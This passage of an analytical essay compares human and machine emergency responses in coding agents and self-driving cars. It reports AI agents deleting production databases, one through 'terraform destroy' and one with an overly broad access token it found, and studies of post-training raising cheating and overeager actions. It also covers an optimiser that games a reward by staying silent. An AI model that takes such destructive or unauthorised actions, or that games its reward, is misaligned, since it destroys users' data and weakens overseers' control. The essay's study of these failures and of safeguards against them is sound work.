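There is much better evidence about an incident from February 2026, because the person responsible published a timeline and took the blame. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (2026), Alexey Grigorev describes how Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, wiped the servers behind his online courses.

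He was using Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud servers and keeps a list, called a state file, of the ones it manages. The deletion took several steps:

1. Grigorev had moved to a new computer and left the state file on the old one. Terraform therefore found nothing on its list and began creating duplicates of servers that already existed.
2. He noticed, stopped the process and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates.
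3. While it worked, he copied over the old Terraform folder for comparison. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live system.
4. The agent ran into difficulty deleting the duplicates individually. It proposed `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything on the list, because this would be "cleaner and simpler".
5. Grigorev read this, found it logical and let it continue.

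The command deleted the database, which held two and a half years of coursework, and its automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a copy that he could not see and restored it 24 hours later.

The agent gave its reason before it acted, which makes the reason better evidence than a later confession, though it could still be incomplete. The reason also fits the other facts, since the duplicates had been created through Terraform. But the list had changed since then, and the agent did not check it. Nothing in the account suggests panic. The agent and its user, Grigorev, shared an unchecked assumption, which is closer to overconfidence. Earlier, the agent had been more cautious than Grigorev. It advised him to keep the new project separate from the course platform, but he overruled it to save $5 to $10 a month.

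### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

Calibration, the match between how confident a system is and how often it is right, is a more precise measure of overconfidence. If a well-calibrated model rates 100 answers as 80% likely to be correct, about 80 of them should be correct.

Pretraining tends to produce good calibration, for the same reason that behaviour cloning reproduces the proportions in its data. For example, in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the average gap between confidence and accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions was 0.7 percentage points for the pretrained model and 7.4 points after post-training. Although many people are badly calibrated, the model's overconfidence in this case was not copied from them.

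Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain how scoring can encourage guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with even a 5% chance of being right then has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. They propose announcing a confidence threshold *t* and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. A model that is right with probability *p* then gains from answering only if

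$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

which is true exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points.

These findings concern exam questions and similar tests. A model that expresses uncertainty about a date may still express high confidence that a database is safe to delete when it isn't.

### A bias towards doing nothing

People tend to judge harm they cause by acting as worse than the same harm caused by failing to act, which psychologists call *omission bias*. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared several language models with a representative US sample of 285 people. When a dilemma set a moral rule against a better overall outcome, the models usually favoured inaction, and they showed a stronger omission bias than the people did.

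Most of the models were also biased towards answering "no". Such a model may answer "no" when asked whether to report a colleague, and "no" again when asked whether to keep quiet, which is the opposite advice. Cheung and colleagues compared versions of models with and without fine-tuning and concluded that both biases probably come from training models to be chatbots. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

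Inaction is often the right emergency response for a software agent, such as when its next step would be to delete a database. But if an intruder is copying that database, doing nothing makes the harm worse, and an agent with a strong omission bias would be like the driver who never brakes. The study tested advice about moral dilemmas, and there is little evidence on how agents with tools behave when waiting is dangerous.

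### Copied from text or rewarded later

Researchers can identify an inherited bias in a driving model by comparing its policy with the people it learned from. For language models, they can make a related comparison between the pretrained model and the finished one. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic took sessions in which a post-trained model had misbehaved, cut them off just before the bad action and had both versions continue them.

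Post-training, when developers began rewarding results, raised the rates of cheating on tasks and of "overeagerness", meaning doing more than the user authorised. It modestly lowered the rates of deception and destructive actions, so the tendency to destroy things was already there after pretraining. In some cases, Anthropic could trace a bad habit to training data that specifically reinforced it.

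The sessions used in this comparison came from post-trained models and had already reached the point just before a bad action, so the pretrained model may have misbehaved partly because the preceding text led towards that action. Pretraining data also include documentation and computer code, so a habit present after pretraining need not come from how people behave in a crisis.

Even so, the evidence suggests that not every fault that looks human came from humans. The desperation pattern seems to come from human writing, but overconfident guessing and the preference for inaction seem to come more from post-training.

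### Changing what the model learns

Anthropic suggests including more examples of people staying composed under pressure in the pretraining data. Nobody appears to have tested this for emergencies, and the Mythos Preview results suggest that composure alone could make some mistakes more likely. Examples of people who stop to check before taking an irreversible step might help more. Anthropic also warns against training a model not to express emotion, since this could teach it to hide the emotional pattern without removing it.

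For overconfidence, developers can change the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had models state a confidence *q* with each answer and rewarded them with

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A confident mistake now scores −1, while a mistake with a stated confidence of 10% scores −0.01. The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. Training this way greatly improved calibration with little effect on accuracy.

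Later training can also reduce destructive behaviour. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a third-party summary of the Mythos Preview system card, reports failure rates of 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview on a test of destructive actions. But 0.8% still means eight failures in every thousand risky situations. Anthropic acknowledges in the system card for the later Mythos 5 that this model too sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions "in service of a user's goals".

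### Asking before an irreversible step

A confirmation step can prevent harm even when the model behaves badly. In tests by Wang and colleagues, requiring the user's confirmation eliminated the harm for all five models. Most of the harm remained when the agents were instead reminded of a rule they already had.

After each tool's output, Wang and colleagues added a warning that named the hazard and its consequence, for example that the tests would delete the live database. This cut the rate of harm to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and lowered it for the other four models. With a note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard, the rate stayed between 83% and 98%. Those rates are far above the 18 to 33% in the main experiment, so this test probably concentrated on cases that usually went wrong. The method also requires someone to know about the hazard in advance so they can write the warning.

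Confirmation may work less well with real users. Grigorev saw what his agent was about to do and allowed it, because the message did not show that the list now included his live database. People also get tired of being asked. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers who switched off approvals because the requests kept interrupting them. Two of their agents later deleted tables in live systems. The tables were temporary, but the set-up would not have protected important ones.

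An agent could instead ask only when it is unsure. Let *p* be the probability that a command is safe, *L* the time lost if it is not, and *c* the time it takes to ask. Asking is worthwhile when (1 − *p*)*L* > *c*, so the agent should skip the question only if

$$p > 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

If asking takes one minute, the confidence it needs depends heavily on whether the mistake can be undone:

| If the command turns out to be a mistake | Time lost | Confidence needed to skip asking |
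| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone must rebuild the data by hand | 40 hours | 99.96% |
| Someone restores a backup | 2 hours | 99.2% |
| Someone presses "undo" | 5 minutes | 80% |

An error rate of 0.04% is one mistake in 2,400 commands, so checking whether an agent's confidence is accurate at that level would take many thousands of comparable decisions. The agent may also be unaware of the hazard, as with the shared database, in which case it will be confident and wrong. It is safer to require confirmation for every irreversible command and let the agent use its own judgement only for steps that someone can easily undo.

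Irreversible commands aren't always obvious. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 cases of agents damaging or leaking files. Overwriting or otherwise altering files was more common (44%) than deleting them (39%), so a system that asks for approval only before deletions would miss many cases. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) adds that a system can require approval for a typed command without being able to tell which files the command will delete.

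Software outside the model has to enforce the approval requirement, because an instruction in the conversation can be lost. The same work describes an agent that deleted a Meta safety director's emails. By the director's account, the agent lost the instruction to wait for approval when it condensed its conversation history to save space.

### Making the mistake reversible

In April 2026, a coding agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, deleted the company's live database. Railway, which hosted the database, gives its account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent had found an access token on the user's computer. The token had far broader permissions than the task needed, and the agent used it to send the delete command directly to Railway's servers.

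Anyone who deleted a database through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their mind, but a command sent directly took effect at once. Railway recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware reports that PocketOS had it back by 27 April. Railway then applied the 48-hour delay to direct commands too.

This agent also confessed, and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* quotes it as saying, "I guessed instead of verifying." That statement is no better evidence of the cause than the Replit agent's claim that it "panicked". The delay would have protected the data whether the agent had guessed, panicked or misread its instructions.

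A car has no equivalent of this safeguard. The driver approaching the pedestrian has about 1.5 s, and each tenth of a second of waiting makes the outcome worse. Delaying a deletion by two days usually takes up only some storage space.

Backups help only if the command that deletes the data can't also delete them. Grigorev's automatic backups disappeared along with his database, and PocketOS's seemed to have gone too. Grigorev now keeps copies that Terraform doesn't manage, and every night a program restores one and checks that it's readable.

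Among file damage cases with a known outcome, 40% of victims could not fully recover their files. The true proportion may be lower, since people are more likely to report losses they couldn't undo. Another 17% of the 207 cases involved leaked secrets, such as passwords and access keys. Backups don't help with leaks, and the owner can only replace the secret before someone uses it.

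## Arguments for keeping and for replacing human responses

The case for copying human emergency responses is stronger for self-driving cars than for software agents. Hardly anyone would argue that a software agent should delete files as hastily as a person might. But people on the road expect a self-driving car to behave like other cars, and its response in an emergency can determine who gets hurt.

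### What other road users expect

One argument for humanlike responses is that other people have to anticipate them.

1. *Road users predict one another from how people usually drive.* They do, and a machine can learn something from the same habits. Landolfi and Dragan (2018), in *Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving*, gave a simulated car a penalty for differing from the drivers around it. For each feature of its movement, such as direction, the penalty is proportional to $d/\sigma^2$, where *d* is the car's distance from its neighbours' average and σ² is the variance among those neighbours. If their spread halves, the pull towards them becomes four times as strong. The car swerved round a stalled vehicle that it couldn't see, because the cars ahead had all swerved. It also followed three cars off the highway at the wrong exit. This works for hazards that other drivers have already met.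 When a pedestrian steps out directly in front of the car, nobody nearby has responded yet, so the car has nothing to follow.

2. *A manoeuvre that people don't expect therefore causes new crashes.* There is some evidence for this. Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues (2019), in *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, attribute part of the crash record of early self-driving prototypes to unexpected braking that led to rear-end collisions. In the reports that companies filed in California in those years, the most common crash was a human driver running into the back of the test car. But a large share of such crashes doesn't prove that the cars braked oddly. Suppose human-driven cars have 100 crashes over some distance, and in 25 of them another driver hits the car from behind. An automated car that prevents 60 of the other 75, and changes nothing else, will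 have 25 rear-end crashes out of 40. The share rises from 25% to 63% even though the car is no harder to predict. Only the number of these crashes per kilometre can reveal a problem.

3. *So a car should respond to an emergency as a person would.* This follows for braking force more than for timing. Suppose a driver is following at 13.4 m/s, takes 1.06 s to reach the brake and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the car ahead stops at 4 m/s², the follower needs a gap of about 7 m. If it stops at 8 m/s², the follower needs 18 m. However, a car that responds to the pedestrian at 20 metres after 0.2 s can stop at only 5.2 m/s², and then a gap of 12 m is enough. The inhumanly quick response is therefore easier on the driver behind than a late panic stop. Even if the follower does hit the car, a bump between two cars at low speed usually does less harm than hitting a pedestrian.

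People inside the car might also be surprised and grab the controls. *Do you trust me? (2023)*, a test-track study by Virginia Tech and Ford, suggests that most would not. Participants believed the car was driving itself at about 45 mph, but an experimenter in the back seat was controlling it. When it braked or swerved to avoid a box, 2 of the 34 people with usable video intervened, both safely. The manoeuvres were mild, at about 3 m/s², so the result may not hold for a full emergency stop.

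### What fast choices reveal

Emergency choices might also be worth copying for moral reasons, if they show what drivers care about. Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017), in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, tested 105 people in a virtual car. Objects, animals or people blocked the two lanes ahead. Participants could not brake, and had either 4 seconds or 1 second to choose which to hit, using arrow keys.

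1. *People make consistent choices in emergencies.* With 4 s, they largely did. A model that gave each obstacle a single value predicted 92% of the choices. It calculates the chance that people will spare one obstacle over another as $1/(1+e^{-(v_1-v_2)})$, so a boy valued at 2.76 has a 65% chance against a man valued at 2.12. With 1 s, the model's accuracy fell to 81%. Some trials had one empty lane, and people still hit the obstacle in 2.8% of the slow trials and 12.0% of the fast ones. Those were almost certainly slips.

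2. *Consistent choices show what people value.* They do so only if the analyst can separate values from slips. The gap between the highest and lowest values in the model was half as wide in the fast trials. Suppose everyone always wants the empty lane. The measured slip rates alone would then shrink the apparent difference in value, which is the logarithm of the odds, from 3.5 to 2.0, or by 44%. A car that took the fast choices at face value would act as if people cared about half as much about what they hit. Participants also showed a slight reluctance to change lanes when they had 4 s, but not when they had 1 s. People may choose differently again when they aren't driving at all. Kallioinen and colleagues describe an experiment by Luzuriaga and others in which people who were programming a car were more willing to endanger its occupants to save pedestrians than people who were driving in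 a simulator.

3. *A car that acts for people should choose as they do.* Keeling (2017), in a commentary on *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, objects that a description of what people do can't establish what a car ought to do. Someone who thinks that snap judgements settle the matter has to explain why, given that people think badly under pressure and designers are under no such pressure. Keeling would start from a worked-out moral theory instead.

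Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2018), in *Response*, answered that the fast and slow choices followed similar patterns, and that philosophers still disagree about which ethical theory is right. Utilitarianism, which aims for the least total harm, could direct a car towards a cyclist because the cyclist was wearing a helmet. They also wrote that they had never proposed copying people without reflection. Designers would start with the measured values and then remove whatever the law or ethics rules out.

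That is a reasonable use of the data, but it gives up the original argument, because designers who correct the choices are following a considered judgement that took human behaviour into account. The experiment is also a poor guide to braking and timing, because participants had no brake and were told that a choice was coming. A similar virtual-driving study, *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017), found that people mostly tried to cause the least overall harm. If that is their aim, a late or weak response fails to achieve it.

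### Staying within known behaviour

Some people also favour imitation because they worry about what an optimiser would do instead. Michael Cohen, an AI researcher at UC Berkeley, has worked on this argument with several co-authors and also shown where it can fail.

1. *An imitator mostly does what its demonstrators would do.* Cohen and Hutter accept this as a reasonable expectation in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, goes further and proves limits on the errors of one idealised imitator. That imitator asks the demonstrator for help when it is uncertain, and it needs to ask less and less over time. A car 1.5 s away from a pedestrian can't ask anyone. Practical imitators also do things that no demonstrator would do, such as averaging a left swerve and a right swerve.

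2. *An optimiser looks for whatever scores highest, including things that no person would do.* The simulated cars in Tartu that drove round the end of a stop line are a good example. The danger depends on how much the system can do, though. A system that controls only the brakes has few ways to surprise anyone, while a software agent with full access to a company's servers has a great many. Restricting the available actions can therefore provide some of the safety that imitation is supposed to provide.

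3. *Tying an optimiser to an imitator keeps it safe.* Developers of language models commonly do this by limiting how far the trained policy π may move from an imitator β. They measure the distance by the average of $\log(\pi/\beta)$ over the actions that π takes. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that the limit can fail in situations the imitator has never met. A careful predictor can't rule out much in a new situation, so it gives some probability to behaviour that the demonstrators would never show. The optimiser can then seize on that behaviour.

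A policy can follow a course of action that the imitator would rarely produce and still move only a small distance from it. If the imitator gives the whole course a probability of 1 in 22,000, a policy that always follows it has moved a distance of only ln(22,000), or about 10. Most of this distance comes from the moment the policy switches, because once a strange pattern has begun, the imitator tends to give a high probability to its continuing.

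Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on a language model that played a teacher talking to a student, with a reward based on how positive the student's replies sounded. With a total distance limit of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. With a limit of 10, the teacher showed a weaker form of the same habit. Real teachers surely stay silent throughout fewer than 1 in 22,000 conversations, so the policy was further from human behaviour than the measured distance suggested. Another language model compared transcripts and rated the original imitator above the optimised teacher 85% of the time at a limit of 10, and 89% at a limit of 20.

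The theoretical result concerns an ideal predictor that no computer can run, and silence in a chat is very different from a dangerous manoeuvre. Still, the experiment is a reason not to assume that a policy near an imitator must behave like a person, especially in an unfamiliar situation such as an emergency.

Cohen and colleagues propose a stricter imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator assigns to it. The probability of an action that the demonstrator might never take can then drop to zero, and the optimiser can't use that action. This is too strict for emergency braking. If one plausible model of human drivers predicts that they never brake within 0.2 s, the car may not do so either. Designers could exempt firm braking in lane from the limit, but they would have to decide in advance that it was safe.

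A more basic objection to imitation as a safety measure is that it also limits how good a system can be. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says that imitation has safety benefits but that there is no reason to expect it to exceed the abilities of the people it copies. Cohen and Hutter wanted an agent that could do better than its human mentor while remaining cautious, though their proof that it would do better covers only a toy case. Familiar behaviour can also be dangerous in a car, because it includes driving on as normal. Several of the driving models that failed to brake for inserted pedestrians did this, and it would have killed someone.

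### Drivers had no time to think

The arguments for replacing human responses begin with why people forgive them.

1. *The law makes allowances for people who face a sudden emergency.* In US negligence law, the *sudden emergency doctrine* compares a person with a reasonably careful person in the same emergency, rather than with someone who had time to weigh the options. In a well-known New York case from 1941, *Cordas v. Peerless Transportation*, an armed robber got into a taxi. The driver braked suddenly and jumped out, and the moving taxi injured a mother and her two children. The court held that the driver had not been negligent. The doctrine doesn't protect people who created the emergency through their own carelessness, for example by following too closely. Some states have dropped the separate instruction to juries, because the ordinary test of reasonable care already takes the circumstances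 into account.

2. *It makes allowances because they had no time to think.* Shock and incomplete information matter too, but lack of time is central. An excuse of this kind doesn't mean that the action was right. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) made this distinction in its eighth rule. A driver who killed one person to save several others would be acting unlawfully, but would not necessarily be culpable. Copying an excused action treats it as an example to follow, which the law never said it was.

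3. *Designers did have time.* The philosopher Patrick Lin has argued that we can forgive a driver for a bad split-second decision, whereas programmers have time to get it right and so bear more responsibility. Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids made a related point in 2016, when they compared crash programming with the trolley problem, the thought experiment in which someone can divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. Programming a car is a decision that many people make together in advance. They are responsible for the result, and they have to work with estimated risks instead of known outcomes.

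4. *So designers can't excuse a machine's mistake in the way that we excuse a driver's.* This is right about the rule they chose, but it doesn't cover everything the car does. Designers had years to decide how hard it should brake. They did not have years to look at this particular street, and the car may have had half a second. If a parked van hid the pedestrian until the last moment, the lack of warning limits what any system could have done. If the car saw the pedestrian and waited a second because drivers usually do, the lack of time explains nothing.

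Having time to think also doesn't guarantee a good answer. The German commission doubted that anyone could write an ethically unquestionable rule for choosing between lives, because so much depends on the actual situation. Lin's argument is strongest for faults that calm reflection can identify, such as braking too gently when the road behind is clear, but it doesn't determine which of two people a car should put at risk.

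### Building in a known fault

A simpler argument asks why anyone would knowingly give a machine a weakness that it doesn't need.

1. *Late and weak braking are faults.* They usually are when the car needs to stop and the road behind is clear. A pause to see which way an oncoming car will go may be reasonable, so the argument doesn't cover every slow response.

2. *Designers can avoid them.* Faster braking systems exist, but the benefit of a particular change is often uncertain. Suppose that it prevents a serious injury in a fraction *b* of real emergencies and causes one in a fraction *c* of false alarms, with *N* false alarms for each real emergency. The change reduces injuries only if $b > Nc$. With ten false stops per emergency and *b* at 20%, it does more harm than good once over 2% of the false stops seriously injure someone. Engineers can measure this, so the objection is a reason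 to test the change.

3. *A fault is worse when designers copy it into every car.* If a car meets an emergency every 100,000 km, a person who drives 15,000 km a year will meet one about every seven years. A fleet of a million such cars will meet 150,000 a year. As Sütfeld and colleagues point out, situations that are very unlikely for one car become likely across a fleet. A mistaken improvement would spread just as widely, however. The advantage of a fleet is that the manufacturer can find and correct a shared mistake, which the German commission said manufacturers must keep doing after they have sold the car.

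4. *Removing the fault harms nobody who could reasonably complain.* This can be false even when total harm falls. Suppose a change cuts serious injuries among pedestrians from 10 to 4 in a year but raises them among cyclists from 3 to 5. The total falls from 13 to 9, yet cyclists are worse off. The commission thought that programming cars to minimise the number of victims could be justified if it reduced the risk to every road user equally, and compared this with vaccination. Before anyone knows who will be in danger, everyone then has a reason to accept the rule. The cyclists in this example don't.

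If a change moves risk from one group to another, someone needs the authority to make it. Manufacturers have the technical knowledge, but also an interest in pleasing the people who buy their cars. The commission worried that even an ethically correct programmed choice would take a life-and-death decision away from the person in the car. Its example was a driver on a hillside road who must either go over a cliff or risk hitting children. It called for an independent public body to study the lessons of such cases, and for public programming guidance that independent experts can review.

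The commission's 20 rules are recommendations without legal force (Bird & Bird, *Guidance notes on automated driving published*, 2017). Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving made some of the same ideas binding. The law requires a car's accident-avoidance system to give human life the highest priority and forbids it to weigh lives by personal characteristics, according to Kriebitz, Max and Lütge in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (2022). They also conclude that the law doesn't deal well with accidents the car can't avoid.

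Whether designers have the authority to decide is a serious problem when they are choosing who bears a risk. It matters much less when a change helps some people without making others less safe. Copying human drivers doesn't avoid the problem, because a designer who copies them has also chosen how to distribute the harm.

### The cyclist in the next lane

These arguments conflict when a car can save the person ahead only by endangering someone else. Suppose a car is travelling at 17.9 m/s (40 mph) on a dry road when a pedestrian steps out 18.5 m ahead, and a cyclist is riding in the next lane. The car can brake at 8 m/s² or accelerate sideways at 5 m/s². Swerving moves it about 1.7 m to the side before it reaches the pedestrian, which is enough to miss someone in the middle of its path. The table uses the US insurance institute's injury figures for the pedestrian and an assumed 12% risk for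 the cyclist.

| Response | Result | Risk of serious injury |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brake after 1.0 s | Hits the pedestrian at 17.6 m/s (39 mph) | Pedestrian, above 52% |
| Brake after 0.2 s | Hits the pedestrian at 9.0 m/s (20 mph) | Pedestrian, 18% |
| Swerve after 0.2 s | Misses the pedestrian | Cyclist, 12% |

A driver who takes a second to respond has no time left to choose, because the pedestrian is by then 0.6 m away. Recordings of such drivers therefore can't show what a machine should do if it responds quickly enough to have a choice. Most of the reduction in risk also comes from braking sooner, which doesn't endanger the cyclist.

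The remaining choice is between an 18% risk to the pedestrian and a 12% risk to the cyclist. An optimiser that minimises injuries will swerve. That would be the wrong choice if the true risk to the cyclist is above 18%, and a small error about the cyclist's position or speed could account for the difference. Predictability is a reason to stay in lane, since the cyclist would have less than a second to react to an unexpected swerve.

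The German rules support the same conclusion, but not conclusively. The ninth rule forbids offsetting victims against one another, and forbids people who create the risks of mobility from sacrificing those who aren't involved. The cyclist is taking part in traffic and so may count as involved, but is in no danger until the car swerves. The rule also allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The commission's members disagreed about some cases of this kind. Some thought it reasonable to save as many people as possible when several were already in danger, but in this case only the pedestrian is in danger before the car swerves.

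Public opinion also tends to favour braking in lane. In *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019) asked 1,638 people about an automated car that could brake in its lane and perhaps hit a pedestrian, or swerve and perhaps hit someone else. Many considered an emergency stop in lane a reasonable default, even when it didn't minimise expected harm. In the first experiment, the other person was a bystander on the pavement. About 70% still preferred to stay in lane when the risk to the bystander was unknown, according to *To crash or swerve?* (2018), a press release about the study.

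The outcome changed how people judged swerving, but not how they judged staying in lane. About 40% preferred the swerve when they learned it had ended without a collision, compared with fewer than 20% when it had ended with one. A manufacturer whose cars swerve can therefore expect more blame after a bad result, even if the decision was sound. This gives it a commercial reason, as distinct from a moral one, to keep cars in lane.

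People may hold machines to this default more firmly than they hold human drivers. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021), which draws on the same research, reports that participants found staying in lane more moral for a computer-driven car than for a human driver. Kallioinen and colleagues found a stronger preference for minimising harm when the car drove itself, which seems to be the opposite result. But in their virtual-reality scenarios the car had to veer left or right, so participants could not choose to stay in lane. People may want a self-driving car to minimise harm when it must steer at someone, but still prefer it to brake in lane when it can.

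Studies also disagree about whether people judge machines more harshly overall. In *Humans, machines, and double standards?* (Mayer, Buchner and Bell, 2023), participants judged crashes in which a car killed either its occupant or one or more pedestrians. They rated every action as less justifiable when an automated car took it than when a human driver did. The difference shrank when the automated car was named Alina and described as having thoughts. By contrast, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) found that the type of driver made no difference in dilemmas where the car would hit either one or five pedestrians.

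With risks as close as 18% and 12%, braking in lane is the better rule. The advantage of swerving is smaller than the likely error in the estimates, and swerving moves the danger to someone who was safe. The rule would be hard to defend if the risks were 80% and 2%. A designer who accepts that has to set a threshold between these cases, and human emergency responses don't show where it belongs.

Slowing down earlier can make the choice unnecessary. At 15.6 m/s (35 mph), the same car would stop just short of the pedestrian without leaving its lane.

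## Which human driver is the standard

People who compare an automated car with "a human driver" can have very different drivers in mind. Four standards are in use:

- The *average driver* stands for everyone on the road, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone.
- The *attentive driver* is sober and is watching the hazard when it appears.
- The *careful and competent driver*, a phrase from British law, also slows down where a hazard is likely.
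- The *best possible response* isn't human at all, and only the brakes, the tyres and the road limit it.

### Four standards for one collision

The pedestrian again steps out 20 m ahead of a car travelling at 13.4 m/s (30 mph), this time from behind a parked van. Suppose that an attentive driver brakes at 8 m/s² after 1.0 s, and that one driver in five is distracted or impaired and doesn't brake at all. A careful and competent driver reacts no faster than the attentive one, but has already noticed the van and slowed to 12 m/s (27 mph).

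| Standard | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Average driver | Hits the pedestrian at 9.6 m/s, on average |
| Attentive driver | Hits at 8.6 m/s |
| Careful and competent driver | Hits at 4.0 m/s |
| Best possible response | Stops about 9 m short |

An automated car that responds after 0.2 s but brakes at only 4 m/s² hits the pedestrian at 6.4 m/s. It passes the first two standards and fails the other two. Its manufacturer could truthfully call it safer than an attentive human, although a careful driver with slower reactions would have hit the pedestrian at a much lower speed.

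The average driver is the easiest standard to beat, because drivers who never brake make the average much worse. A car that always took 1.05 s to react and then braked at 8 m/s² would hit the pedestrian at 9.2 m/s, which beats the average even though the car reacts more slowly than every attentive driver in the example. Replacing all drivers with that car would still reduce harm, so the standard makes some sense for public policy. But beating the average doesn't excuse a crash that any sober driver would have avoided. Philip Koopman, the safety specialist who commented on the Santa Monica collision, argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that the public will judge these cars crash by crash, whatever the overall statistics.

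*The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) separates the two parts of "careful and competent". Careful means recognising a risk in good time, and competent means driving well once the situation is critical. In the table, the careful driver is no more competent than the attentive one, so the whole improvement from 8.6 to 4.0 m/s comes from slowing down by 3 mph. However, slowing for every parked van makes journeys longer.

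The best possible response is too strict as a general requirement, because almost any car could have had better brakes or sensors. It is more useful for finding crashes that nobody could have prevented by braking. If the pedestrian steps out 10 m ahead, a car at 13.4 m/s can't stop in time even if it immediately brakes at 8 m/s².

### A driver who never looks away

Waymo compares its cars with a model of a human driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". Waymo (2022) describes this driver as always attentive and never tired. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) uses NIEON as the pass mark for emergencies that another road user starts. The paper acknowledges that no real group of drivers performs this well, because everyone sometimes looks away from the road.

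The model has to predict when such a driver would respond. Traditional reaction times range from about 0.7 s for an event the driver expects to 1.5 s for a surprise. A laboratory test times the response from the moment a light comes on, but on the road there may be no clear moment to start timing, for example when the car ahead slows down gradually.

Engström, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts*, start the clock when the driver first sees something surprising, meaning something that conflicts with what they expected to happen. The driver responds once enough surprising evidence has built up. In the simple version of the model, analysts study a recording and mark the time *t*₁ when that evidence begins and the time *t*₂ when it is clear that the driver must act. The predicted response time, counted from *t*₁, follows a straight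 line:

$$RT = \alpha + \beta\,(t_2 - t_1)$$

Engström and colleagues fitted the line to the responses of human drivers in real crashes and near-crashes from SHRP2, the US project that put cameras in volunteers' cars. With invented values of α = 0.5 s and β = 0.6, a driver responds after 0.62 s to a pedestrian who comes fully into view within 0.2 s. A driver behind a car that takes 2 s to slow down noticeably responds after 1.7 s. Both drivers are paying full attention, but the second has less evidence of a hazard at first.

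This method makes the standard depend on people's judgement of when the surprise began. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) tries to reduce that dependence by calculating surprise from a model of how road users normally move. The data also cover only crashes and near-crashes, so a model fitted to them can't learn from drivers who slowed down early enough to prevent both.

NIEON is better than any human in one respect. The simulation tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, then keeps whichever turned out best. A human driver has to guess which side will be open, and sometimes guesses wrong. Most drivers in Johnson and colleagues' simulator did so when an oncoming car came down the middle of their lane. Partly for this reason, Waymo doesn't require its car to beat NIEON in every variation of a scenario, and instead compares results across groups of similar scenarios.

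Kusano and colleagues justify the choice of NIEON partly by its results. In reconstructions of real fatal crashes, the model took the place of the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake, and it prevented 84% of the serious injury risk. This makes it a demanding test of emergency responses, though it is much less informative about driving that keeps emergencies from arising.

### The driver in the UN regulation

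UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that take over driving in a motorway lane. As *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) explains, the regulation simulates "a skilled and attentive human driver" in three types of scenario: another car cuts in, the car ahead moves out of the lane and reveals an obstacle, or the car ahead brakes. Any collision the simulated driver avoids counts as preventable, and the automated car must avoid it too.

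The original model came from Japan's delegation, according to *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023). When another car cuts in, the simulated driver goes through these steps:

1. The driver notices a risk once the centre of the other car is 0.375 m from the centre of its lane.
2. The driver spends 0.4 s assessing the risk.
3. Another 0.75 s passes before braking begins.
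4. Braking builds up over 0.6 s to 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²) and stays there.

The model driver never steers. Suppose it is travelling at 90 km/h when a car doing a steady 70 km/h starts to cut in, so the gap shrinks by 5.6 m every second. After the driver notices the risk, the gap shrinks by 6.4 m before braking starts, 2.9 m while the braking builds up and 0.7 m after that. The driver therefore avoids a collision only if the gap was at least 10 m when it noticed the risk. An automated car that braked at full strength after 0.2 s would need about 3 m, so at gaps between 3 and 10 m it could prevent a crash that is counted as unpreventable under the regulation.

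A single dividing line also doesn't show how much drivers vary. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) proposes estimating the likelihood that a skilled and attentive driver would fail to avoid a collision. But the estimate still depends on the simulated driver behaving like a real one, and the study leaves checking this to future work.

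Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, checked this for the original model and for a second one that the regulation also allows. The second model, which *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* also covers, starts braking gently when a gap becomes uncomfortable and brakes harder as the danger grows. Olleja and colleagues replaced the human driver with each model in simulations of 38 near-crashes from SHRP2 in which another vehicle had cut in.

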